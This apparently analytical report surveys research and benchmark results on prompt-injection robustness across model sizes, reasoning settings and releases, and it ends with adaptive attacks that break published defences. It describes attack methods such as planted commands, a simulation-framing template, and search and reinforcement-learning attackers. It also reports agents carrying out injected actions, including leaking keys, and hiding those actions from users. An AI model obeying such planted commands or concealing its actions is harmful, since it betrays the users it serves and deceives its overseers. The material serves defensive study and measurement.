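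Classifiers suit this kind of experiment because nobody has to judge whether the attack worked, and because models across three orders of magnitude in size can do the task, including one with 14 million parameters that could not run a mailbox. The results also apply fairly directly to one part of an agent's defences, since many safeguards are themselves classifiers that read incoming content and flag suspected injections. Howe and colleagues give little reason to expect that just building such a filter on a larger model would strengthen it without adversarial training.

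### Planted commands in open models

*Inverse Scaling* describes the oldest evidence on prompt injection itself, a 2022 contest in which models above a certain training compute did worse. Those models predate most of the training that now teaches models which sources to obey, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Several studies from 2026 have tested newer model families.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested five sizes of Qwen-2.5 and one Llama model on the same 480 prompts. Each prompt combines one of 40 planted commands with one of six ways of framing it and one of two kinds of harmless data. The last column of the table is an illustration explained below.

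| Model | Accuracy without attack | Attack success rate | Implied rate of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 75% | 32.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% | 40.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B (compressed) | 100% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 27.1% | 27.1% |

Attacks on the Qwen models succeed more often as the models grow, at least up to 7 billion parameters, but the smallest model may only look more resistant because it is less capable. It fails a quarter of the tasks even without an attack, so it probably fails some of the attacker's as well. If a model completes the commands it accepts as often as it completes ordinary tasks, dividing the attack success rate by the accuracy gives the share of planted commands it accepted. By this rough measure, the smallest model accepts about as many as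 the largest, and there is no trend with size, though the real completion rates could be quite different. The drop in attack success from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters is also uncertain, because a gap of 4.5 points on at most 480 prompts could be chance, and the researchers compressed the 14-billion model to fit it on one graphics card.

Attacks succeed 20 points less often on the Llama model than on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, though the two are about the same size and equally accurate. That gap is larger than the 15-point range across all the Qwen sizes. Yu and colleagues suggest that differences in training, or in how each family formats a conversation, could account for it.

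Their study also suggests that small models don't obey injected commands simply because they are too small to register the difference between instructions and data. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal states, to tell whether a piece of text was an instruction or just data. In all six models, the probes classified text in unfamiliar templates perfectly within the first 30% of the model's layers. In the smallest Qwen model, they did so by the second of 24 layers. Even this very small model therefore contained the information that the command came from untrusted data, yet it still obeyed about a third of the commands. This test was easier than the study's main one, which controls more strictly for formatting, so the probes may partly have relied on surface cues.

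Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a clearer account in *BASIS* of when size helps and when it hurts. They tested six models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on judging sentiment, translating, summarising and answering questions about a passage. Each text contained a planted command. They also wrote six versions of the developer's prompt. The middle versions added features such as delimiters around the text, while the strongest two repeated the task after the text and stated safety rules explicitly.

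Their robustness score comes from a probe that uses a model's attention patterns to predict whether the model will obey the planted command. The score is one minus the average predicted probability, so higher is better. It is a proxy for attack success rate, and the two have a rank correlation of −0.99 across 144 combinations of model, task and prompt. Three of the six models belong to the Qwen3 family, and their average scores were as follows.

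| Developer's prompt | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (weakest) | 0.420 | 0.355 | 0.206 |
| Level 2 (delimiters) | 0.399 | 0.452 | 0.390 |
| Level 4 | 0.473 | 0.770 | 0.748 |
| Level 5 (strongest) | 0.516 | 0.814 | 0.837 |

The largest model is the easiest to hijack with the weakest prompt and the hardest with the strongest, while the prompt makes little difference to the smallest model. One would expect this if size mainly makes a model better at following instructions. A large model follows the planted command well when that is the most explicit instruction it has, but it also follows the developer's instructions well when they clearly say what to do with such commands. Tests of the same models would therefore show resistance falling with size if the prompts were weak and rising with size if they were careful.

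The pattern has exceptions. At level 4, the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly better than the 32-billion one. Model family also mattered. Gemma2-2B, the second smallest of the six, had the best score with the weakest prompt, at 0.587. Scores also varied widely by task. With the weakest prompt, they averaged 0.622 for answering questions about a passage and 0.265 for translation. Qin and colleagues suggest that a model asked to transform a text faithfully is more likely to pass on or act on whatever the text contains.

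Even within one model family and one kind of attack, which size is hardest to fool can depend on the details of the attack. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. They used three models from the same series, with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. As far as they knew, none had undergone adversarial training. In one attack, they inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer, which should never raise the score but did so more often with larger models. In other attacks, they edited a bad answer word by word to make it outscore a good one, and the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool.

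Training again made far more difference. When Tamber and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on answers with inserted sentences, the share of such sentences that raised its score fell from 2.33% to 0.03%. For a much smaller model that ranks search results, the same kind of training cut the figure from 21.1% to 0.2%. But training the search model on token swaps chosen with gradients, which is close to what GCG does, left the figure at 21.8%. This is a reason to be cautious about applying the classifier results to agents, since a model that has learned to resist strings of gibberish may be no better at ignoring a well-formed sentence that shouldn't be there.

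### A theorem that favours size

*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the most explicit argument that size itself makes a model more robust, based on a theorem and a test of 21 models.

The theorem is about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input. Each task is a hidden list of d weights. The model sees N examples, each consisting of d numbers and a noisy weighted sum of them, and must predict the sum for a new set of numbers. An adversary can shift the mix of tasks that the model meets by a distance of up to ρ. (The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.) The model's expected error in the worst case is then at most

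normal error + C₁ × ρ × √(d/m) + C₂ × ρ²/√N + a remainder of order 1/N

Here C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N, and m is the width of each attention head, the part of a model that relates one piece of its input to another. Wider heads shrink the second term. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed tolerable increase in error, the largest shift a model can withstand grows at least in proportion to √m. At that minimum rate, a model would need heads four times as wide to withstand twice the shift.

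The authors checked the key derivations with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so any problem lies in the assumptions. The theorem covers a one-layer model with linear attention, a simplification that today's leading language models generally don't use. The proof starts from a lemma stating that such a model, once fully trained, makes the same predictions as ridge regression, a standard statistical method. The authors acknowledge that this lemma is the main point of failure for real models, because it depends on linear attention.

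A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes larger models are less sensitive to changes in the task, and gives no independent reason to believe this. The formula for ridge regression doesn't contain m, the width of a model's heads. If every fully trained model makes the same predictions whatever that width, wider heads cannot make the predictions more robust. The factor √(d/m) enters the proof through the separate assumption that sensitivity falls as heads get wider.

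The test on real models used a different adversary. Each model saw a few labelled examples of safe and unsafe text, some with the wrong label, and then had to classify a new text. Its safe radius was the largest share of wrong labels at which its accuracy stayed above 70%. Among Qwen2.5 chat models given eight examples, the safe radius rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. With four examples, the 3-billion model did slightly better than the 7-billion one, at 0.60 against 0.57. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's greater depth (36 layers against 28). But depth didn't help in another family, Cerebras-GPT, where a 24-layer model had a safe radius of 0.20, compared with 0.30 for a 12-layer model with heads of the same width.

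A safe radius above 0.5 is odd, because it means the model still answers correctly when most of its examples are wrong. It can't be learning the labels from those examples, so presumably it can already recognize unsafe text and largely ignores the examples. This robustness is useful, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because the theorem describes a model that infers its task from the examples.

The safe radius also mixes robustness with competence. All models from two older families, BLOOM and OPT, scored close to zero because they could not reach 70% accuracy even with correct labels. Across the 21 models, the correlation between accuracy on clean examples and safe radius was 0.90. Howe and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only the examples a model got right before the attack, and in their results larger models had a much less consistent advantage.

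Above all, the adversary in both the theorem and the test corrupts the evidence that a model learns from rather than planting a command, so the model never has to choose between two parties who want different things. Zhang and colleagues found that the chat version of the 3-billion-parameter model had the same safe radius as the version without instruction training, and took this as a sign that capacity drives robustness. That may be right for mislabelled examples, but it would be surprising if it held for injection, which depends heavily on which instructions a model has learned to obey.

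### More thinking with the same weights

Reasoning effort is easier to isolate than size because researchers can vary how long a single model thinks before it answers, which holds training exactly constant. Comparing sizes requires different models, and their training is never exactly the same.

OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba and colleagues, January 2025) tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The researchers varied how much the model thought and how hard the attacker tried, without any adversarial training for the tasks they studied. In some tests, the attacker tried to get a particular wrong answer to a math problem. In others, the attacker planted commands in web pages that a model read while looking up answers to factual questions. In many of these tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model spent more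 time thinking.

However, more thinking did not reliably stop attacks that sought help with something harmful. A sum has one right answer that a model can check, but rules about harmful content don't clearly cover every case, so an attacker can search for a request that they seem to allow. Thinking for longer doesn't make an unclear rule clearer. Some injections pose a similar problem, because a model can't work out just by thinking for longer whether its user really authorised an action, as an email claims.

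The researchers also found attacks that target the model's thinking. One persuades the model to think less, which removes the protection. Another, which they call "nerd sniping", draws it into long, unproductive thinking that uses a lot of computation without making the model safer. The amount of thinking is therefore an imperfect guide to how much of it goes into checking where an instruction came from.

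In CAVEAT, a test from September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.7% at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at higher effort, which shows that effort can bring a large benefit in a current model. But CAVEAT tests commercial steering, in which someone tries to bias a model's advice towards a seller's interests, rather than classic injection. A biased product description need not contain any command, and the model's job is to weigh the claims against what the user needs. More reasoning understandably helps with that, but the benefit may not carry over to an email containing a command to forward private messages.

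Anthropic's prompt injection tests of its Claude models give mixed results. The rates in different rows of this table measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Model and test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, coding, within 200 attempts | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.5, computer use, within 200 attempts | 28.6% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 17.44% | 7.03% |
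| Opus 4.8, browsing | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use, per attempt | 0.39% | 0.54% |

The difference in the Opus 5 row is small enough to ignore, at about four successful attempts out of 2,800. The Opus 4.8 results are harder to dismiss, because thinking cut the attack success rate by more than half in coding but raised it by more than three quarters in browsing.

Thinking could raise the attack success rate even if it makes the model better at spotting injections, provided it also helps a hijacked agent navigate a website and finish the attacker's task. Suppose that without thinking, the model accepts 40% of planted commands and completes 44.5% of those it accepts, for an attack success rate of 17.8%. If thinking lowers acceptance to 35% but raises completion to 90%, the rate climbs to 31.5%. The acceptance and completion figures are invented to match the two published rates, and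 other explanations fit equally well. For example, a model that thinks at length about a hostile page may come to accept the page's account of what the user wants. A test that separately recorded whether the model began the attacker's task and whether it finished would help distinguish between these explanations.

Until someone publishes such a test, a forecaster should at least find out which setting people will use. Thinking adds expense and delay, so a business may well use less of it for an agent that handles thousands of routine emails a day. A forecast based on the developer's best configuration would then overstate that agent's safety, or understate it if Opus 4.8's browsing results are typical.

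## The trend across model releases on shared tests

Controlled experiments suggest that training does more than size to make a model resist attacks, but most of these experiments use small open models. To compare the commercial models behind real email assistants, researchers have to test many of them against the same attacks. The largest such test is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

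### Capability and robustness in the Arena

Each participant picked a scenario and wrote text to fill one gap in it, such as the body of an email or a comment in a code file. They could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks that must work in a single turn. The site hid the models' names so that their reputations wouldn't attract or deter attackers.

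In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid it from the user in its final reply. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about 53% of those. Opus 4.5 passed the concealment check in about 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took that action in roughly 2% of all attempts. Most of the seventeenfold gap in success rates therefore comes from how often the agents took the harmful action, though Opus 4.5 was also about half as likely to hide the action after taking it.

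The researchers compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, meaning that more capable models tended to be slightly harder to hijack. If capability had no effect, a sample of 13 models would still produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time (p = 0.3). But the sample is also too small to rule out a large effect, since the usual 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about −0.74 to +0.29. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because models from the same company share much of their training and so aren't fully independent observations.

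Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training recipe than on its capability.

Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest. However, Haiku ran with thinking on, while the other two ran with it off. When the researchers later reran a set of attacks on Kimi K2, thinking lowered the success rate from 35% to 30%. If thinking helped Haiku in the same way, the gap between Haiku and the other two would be larger with thinking off for all three. Among Amazon's models, generation may matter more than tier. Nova 2 Lite, from a cheaper tier but a newer generation, was both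 more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier.

Training a model to resist prompt injection isn't always enough to prevent it. Meta's SecAlign-70B is an open model trained specifically to resist injected commands. When the organisers later collected up to nine successful attacks per model in each scenario, they got 217 against SecAlign and 163 against GPT-5, even though SecAlign couldn't be tested in the scenarios that required reading a screen.

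### Attacks that beat strong models also beat weak ones

Dziemian and colleagues reran all 2,679 attacks in that collection against the original 13 models and two others, except for screen-based attacks on models that cannot read images. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL 235B never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

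The researchers suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models rely on simpler tricks. One template worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only minor changes of wording, which supports the idea of a shared weakness. It included a claim that the agent was inside a simulation and a fake control panel for that simulation.

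Because of this pattern, a fixed set made mostly of attacks on weaker models will also overstate a strong model's resistance, and that of next year's models even more. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks were drawn from successes against Opus 4.5, compared with 344 from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, because so few attacks on Opus had succeeded. When the whole set was run against Opus 4.5, about 67 attacks (2.5%) worked. At least half of the 44 worked again, so they made up roughly a third or more of those successes despite being less than 2% of the set.

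Still, the reruns provide a fair comparison of two generations from one company. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the attacks had been written for the older model, which put it at a disadvantage. Even if all 344 of those attacks had worked again, the rest would have succeeded about 37% of the time, more than twice the newer model's rate.

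### Newer models on the follow-up benchmark

The IPI benchmark grew out of the Arena and has two versions. Anthropic used the first, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, in its July 2026 report on Opus 5. It reported results for its next flagship, Claude Fable 5.1, on an updated version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. All the models ran with thinking on. Dashes mark rates that the reports omit or give only on a chart.

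| Model | First version, 1 attempt | First version, 15 attempts | Updated version, 1 attempt | Updated version, 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | – | 9.2% |
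| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% | – | – |

The Claude models' results form a separate group. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. The real gap may be even larger, because Gray Swan tested other companies' models through public interfaces that may include safeguards, but tested the Claude models without defences specific to injection.

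One reason for caution, though, is that Anthropic proposed the original competition, helped build the benchmark and chooses what to publish from it. Another is that after the competition, Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks that had worked on its own models. A company that trains on those attacks will do better on similar ones in later tests, but may not improve as much on new kinds of attack.

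The update shows roughly how much the choice of attacks matters. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, although Anthropic hadn't released a new version of the model. Gray Swan had added newer attacks and nine scenarios. It had also dropped the models that participants had practised on, which removed one source of unfairness. The two versions of the test are also harder to compare because Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. When a classifier detects possible misuse for hacking, the older Opus 4.8 answers in place of the newer model.

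Opus 4.8 answered 23% of Fable 5.1's runs, so Fable 5.1's score partly reflects the other model. The effect seems small. Attackers succeeded once in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four times in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but five successes are too few to detect a modest difference between the two. The remaining weakness was mainly in computer use, where attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and never in tool use.

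Anthropic's later releases continue the trend. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model as more resistant to injection. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the small Haiku 5.5 had also improved, so the gains aren't confined to the largest models.

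Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is also more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, an Anthropic guide for developers, lists pasted text in users' messages among the things to handle differently with this model. The two may be connected. If a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat, any malicious instructions in it become part of the user's own message, and a model that has learned to resist instructions in tool outputs may not resist them as well there. Tests that plant attacks only in tool outputs would miss this weakness.

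### The same three models in opposite orders

The three versions of GPT-5.6, from most to least capable, are Sol, Terra and Luna. On the IPI benchmark, the more capable versions were harder to hijack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's own test of indirect injection ranked them in the reverse order.

| Model | IPI benchmark, within 15 attempts | OpenAI's indirect test, average rate |
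|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

The number of attempts explains most of the difference in attack success rates. A single attempt against Sol on the IPI benchmark succeeded 3.1% of the time, which is close to OpenAI's figure. The number of attempts could also explain part of the change in the models' ranking. If successful attacks on Luna are spread over many scenarios while those on Sol are concentrated in a few, Luna will look much worse after 15 attempts even if the two models have similar success rates after one.

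A difference in capability could also explain the reversal, because a hijacked agent still has to complete the attacker's task. Suppose Sol accepts 4% of planted commands in OpenAI's test and completes 94% of those, while Luna accepts 6% and completes 49%. Their attack success rates would be about 3.8% and 2.9%, close to the published ones, even though Luna is easier to deceive. On a test where the attacker's tasks are simple enough for Luna to finish, Sol would have the lower rate. The published averages can't show whether this happened. The two tests also use different attacks, and attacks developed against a company's strongest model may work best on that model.

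In OpenAI's test, Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker. Its failure rate was about 75 times higher when commands arrived in content that an agent was processing. A headline that gives only the direct-attack rate would therefore understate the risk to an email assistant, which processes messages that attackers can write.

Other results also suggest that model size does not consistently predict resistance. Anthropic reported that in a week-long contest in 2026, expert attackers who didn't know which model they faced succeeded in 0.19% of attempts against both Opus 4.8 and the smaller Sonnet 5. The rate for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5's predecessor in the same tier, was 1.41%, so the overall rate differed between generations but not between tiers. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in coding (0.1% against 0.41%) and worse in tool use (0.35% against 0%).

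### Two university studies

University researchers have less reason to favour any company's models. *INFUSE*, from Vanderbilt University, tested agents that work through a command line, one command at a time. In each run, the agent had one of 40 tasks, such as fixing an error or deploying a server, and met one of 56 attacks, planted in places such as a file, a file's name or a program's output. One attack was a comment telling the agent to upload a private security key. Across 19 models and 26,220 runs without defences, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, as judged by a language model.

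Neither newer nor larger models were consistently more resistant. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% against GPT-5-Nano, the smallest of the GPT-5 models tested. Among open models, the larger one was more resistant in the Llama and Gemma families, but in the Qwen2.5 family attacks succeeded more often against the 32-billion-parameter model (25.7%) than the 14-billion one (20.9%). Across models, the correlation between attack success and scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28. Dziemian and colleagues found almost the same weak relationship using different attacks and a different measure of capability, which makes it a little more believable that capability gives slight protection.

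GPT-5 often treated a planted instruction as a necessary step of the job and carried it out along with the user's task. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything. Competence explains only part of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 completed 92.5% of ordinary tasks and Nano 65%, but after the rough correction used earlier for the Qwen models, GPT-5 still accepted an estimated 28% of planted commands, against 13% for Nano.

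Several of these numbers are uncertain. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, and the researchers warn against reading this as robustness. Automated checks for concrete damage, such as a stolen file, put GPT-5 at 25.8% and GPT-5.4 at 19.6%, a much smaller improvement than the judge's scores showed. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22% worked again. Part of that drop would probably have occurred even in the original software, because an attack that succeeds once often fails on a second try. Even so, comparisons of releases are most reliable when the software around the model stays the same.

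A simple change to an agent's software can also affect attack success more than a new model release does. On a selection of especially vulnerable tasks, adding explicit warnings about injection to the agent's instructions cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. With the warnings, some agents did worse at their ordinary work and others did better.

Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, studied a simpler task. Models graded 72 student essays and 72 research papers from 0 to 10, with or without a hidden instruction to award full marks. The researchers varied the instruction's length and put it at the beginning, middle or end of the text. They repeated every combination ten times, for about 40,000 trials.

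The hidden instructions raised scores by an average of only 2.6 percentage points for the three leading models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro), but by nearly 20 points for GPT-4o mini. Because GPT-4o mini is older and smaller than the others, the study can't separate the effect of size from that of newer training. Among the leading models, long instructions at the beginning or middle of research papers raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores by more than 10 points, while Opus 4.5's scores barely changed.

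Wanjura and colleagues used plain, unoptimised commands, so their results mostly show that leading models have learned to ignore the crudest attacks. They found that these models mentioned the hidden instruction in only 1.4% of trials. A teacher who relied on such a model would usually get a fair grade without learning that the student had tried to cheat. Users will therefore report fewer attacks than are attempted, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that attackers have given up.

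### What two releases imply about the future

The obvious next step is to turn the benchmark figures into a trend. If an attack success rate falls by a constant proportion each day, then

halving time = days between releases × ln 2 ÷ ln(earlier rate ÷ later rate)

Anthropic's Opus 5 came out 57 days after Opus 4.8, and the success rate for attackers with 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. At that pace, the rate would halve about every 39 days (57 × ln 2 ÷ ln(5.5 ÷ 2.0)). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol 64 days after GPT-5.5, and the rate fell from 20.8% to 20.0%, which gives a halving time of about 1,130 days, or three years. Both calculations are illustrations. If these trends continued for a year, the rate would be about 0.003% for Anthropic's model and 16% for OpenAI's.

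A forecast can depend on which trend is used. The sample question proposed earlier is whether the middle model of three leading companies will score below 5% on this benchmark by June 30, 2027. A model at 20% would have to halve its score twice to reach 5%. That would take 11 weeks at the pace of the two Opus releases and more than six years at the pace of the two GPT releases.

Neither number is very reliable. An exponential curve has two adjustable parameters, so it fits any two points exactly, leaving no errors to judge the fit by. The same points are also consistent with a one-off improvement, or with a decline that levels off because some attacks depend on facts the model can't check.

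The differences between the points are also small for a test with only 28 scenarios. If the benchmark averages over them, each scenario contributes up to 3.6 percentage points, so the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% could come from a single scenario in which attackers used to succeed almost every time and now never do. The difference between the two GPT models is less than a quarter of that maximum. A slightly different choice of scenarios could easily have turned this difference into an increase, and then there would be no halving time to calculate.

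Rounding also makes the halving time uncertain. With single attempts, the Opus rate fell from 0.5% to 0.2%, which gives a halving time of 43 days. But the unrounded rates could be anywhere from 0.45% to 0.55% and from 0.15% to 0.25%, so the halving time could be anywhere from 30 to 67 days.

The result also depends on which releases one picks. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which scored 2.6%, and Sonnet 5, which scored 5.9%. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Sonnet 5 would show vulnerability rising. Someone who took each model's figure from the latest report, without noticing that the benchmark had changed, would compare 5.5% for Opus 4.8 with 4.8% for Opus 5 and get a halving time of 290 days. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the two Claude products in its title are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a chart that plotted them separately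 would count one round of training twice.

### Why the maker matters more than the date

Models become more robust when someone trains them to be, but a halving time only accounts for when they were released. On the first version of the IPI benchmark, every Claude model scored between 2.0% and 5.9% and every GPT model between 20.0% and 43.9%. A model's developer therefore predicts its score far better than the month of mid-2026 in which it came out. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded nearly four times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 4.8, even though GPT-5.6 Sol is newer.

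This doesn't prove that adversarial training is the reason, because companies also differ in their data, model sizes and methods, and disclose little about them. But general capability is a poor alternative explanation, because it correlates only weakly with robustness in the Arena and in INFUSE. Deliberate training has produced effects this large in controlled experiments.

A company's ranking can also change. In the contest that included Sonnet 5, attackers succeeded 6.66% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.08% against GPT-5.5. On the updated IPI benchmark a few months later, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best (lowest) score of any non-Anthropic model, at 9.2%, while most of the others scored between 24% and 53%. The tests differ, so the figures aren't comparable, but Google seems to have caught up quickly, and with a model from its cheaper line.

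The change between an older and a newer model in the same product line, measured on the same test, is a sounder starting point than a halving time. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

| Older and newer model | Test | Older | Newer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 | Expert contest | 1.41% | 0.19% | −87% |
| Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | IPI, updated, 15 attempts | 6.5% | 1.0% | −85% |
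| Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | IPI, first version, 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% | −64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Arena attacks, rerun | 45% | 16% | −64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 | INFUSE | 18.5% | 8.4% | −55% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.4 | INFUSE | 26.3% | 12.6% | −52% |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI, first version, 15 attempts | 20.8% | 20.0% | −4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | INFUSE | 17.6% | 41.9% | +138% |

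The rate fell in seven of the eight comparisons, and by more than half in six. The exception is probably overstated, because the newer Flash-Lite model faced a batch of 20 especially effective attacks that the older one didn't. The comparisons are not a random sample, and half come from Anthropic, which publishes the most. Some pairs of models are also much further apart in time than others, and one pair was compared on a test whose participants had practised on the older model or its contemporaries. Given these limits, a forecaster might reasonably expect known attacks to succeed less than half as often against the next model in a line as against the current one, while leaving a substantial chance that it will be no better. The estimate should be more optimistic for a company with a record of large reductions and less so for one whose last release barely improved.

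## How results change when attackers adapt to the model

Most evidence that newer models resist injection better comes from fixed attack sets, but real attackers can change their attacks. If an email fails to hijack an assistant, the attacker can reword it and try again, and when a developer releases a new model, attackers can look for whatever still works on it.

Suppose a model is open to 30 kinds of attack, and researchers have found 20 of them and put them in a test. The next model resists 18 of those 20, partly because its developer trained it on similar attacks, but only 3 of the 10 that nobody had found. The test shows a 90% improvement, but the number of kinds that work has fallen by only 70%, from 30 to 9, and an attacker needs just one of those 9 to succeed.

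Researchers faced this problem years ago with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier choose the wrong label. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that they could get past 13 recently published defences. The researchers who developed those defences had tried to test them against adaptive attackers but missed the weaknesses. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, so an attacker had to study each defence and tailor the attack to it.

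### Twelve defences before and after adaptation

Five years later, Tramèr and Carlini took part in a similar exercise for language models, in a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

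Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording automatically optimised to prevent jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta's SecAlign-70B train the model itself. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that try to detect attacks.

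Data Sentinel and MELON both depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarising task. If the agent makes the same tool calls, the instruction to make them probably came from the untrusted text.

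All the attackers followed the same cycle of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the most promising attempts and revising them. Nasr and colleagues used four versions:

- A gradient attacker used the model's internals to choose which tokens to change. The researchers found this kind unreliable and used it only against RPO.
- A reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model that saw how its target responded, tried again up to five times in a session, and received further training on the results.
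- A search attacker used one language model to rewrite earlier attempts and another to grade them from 1 to 10. The grades matter because an attacker told only "success" or "failure" has nothing to build on until something works.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows results for two of the four models that the search attacker targeted, using 80 AgentDojo cases. The "fixed" columns give the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack template, and the "adaptive" columns give the share of cases that the search attacker broke within 800 queries.

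| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
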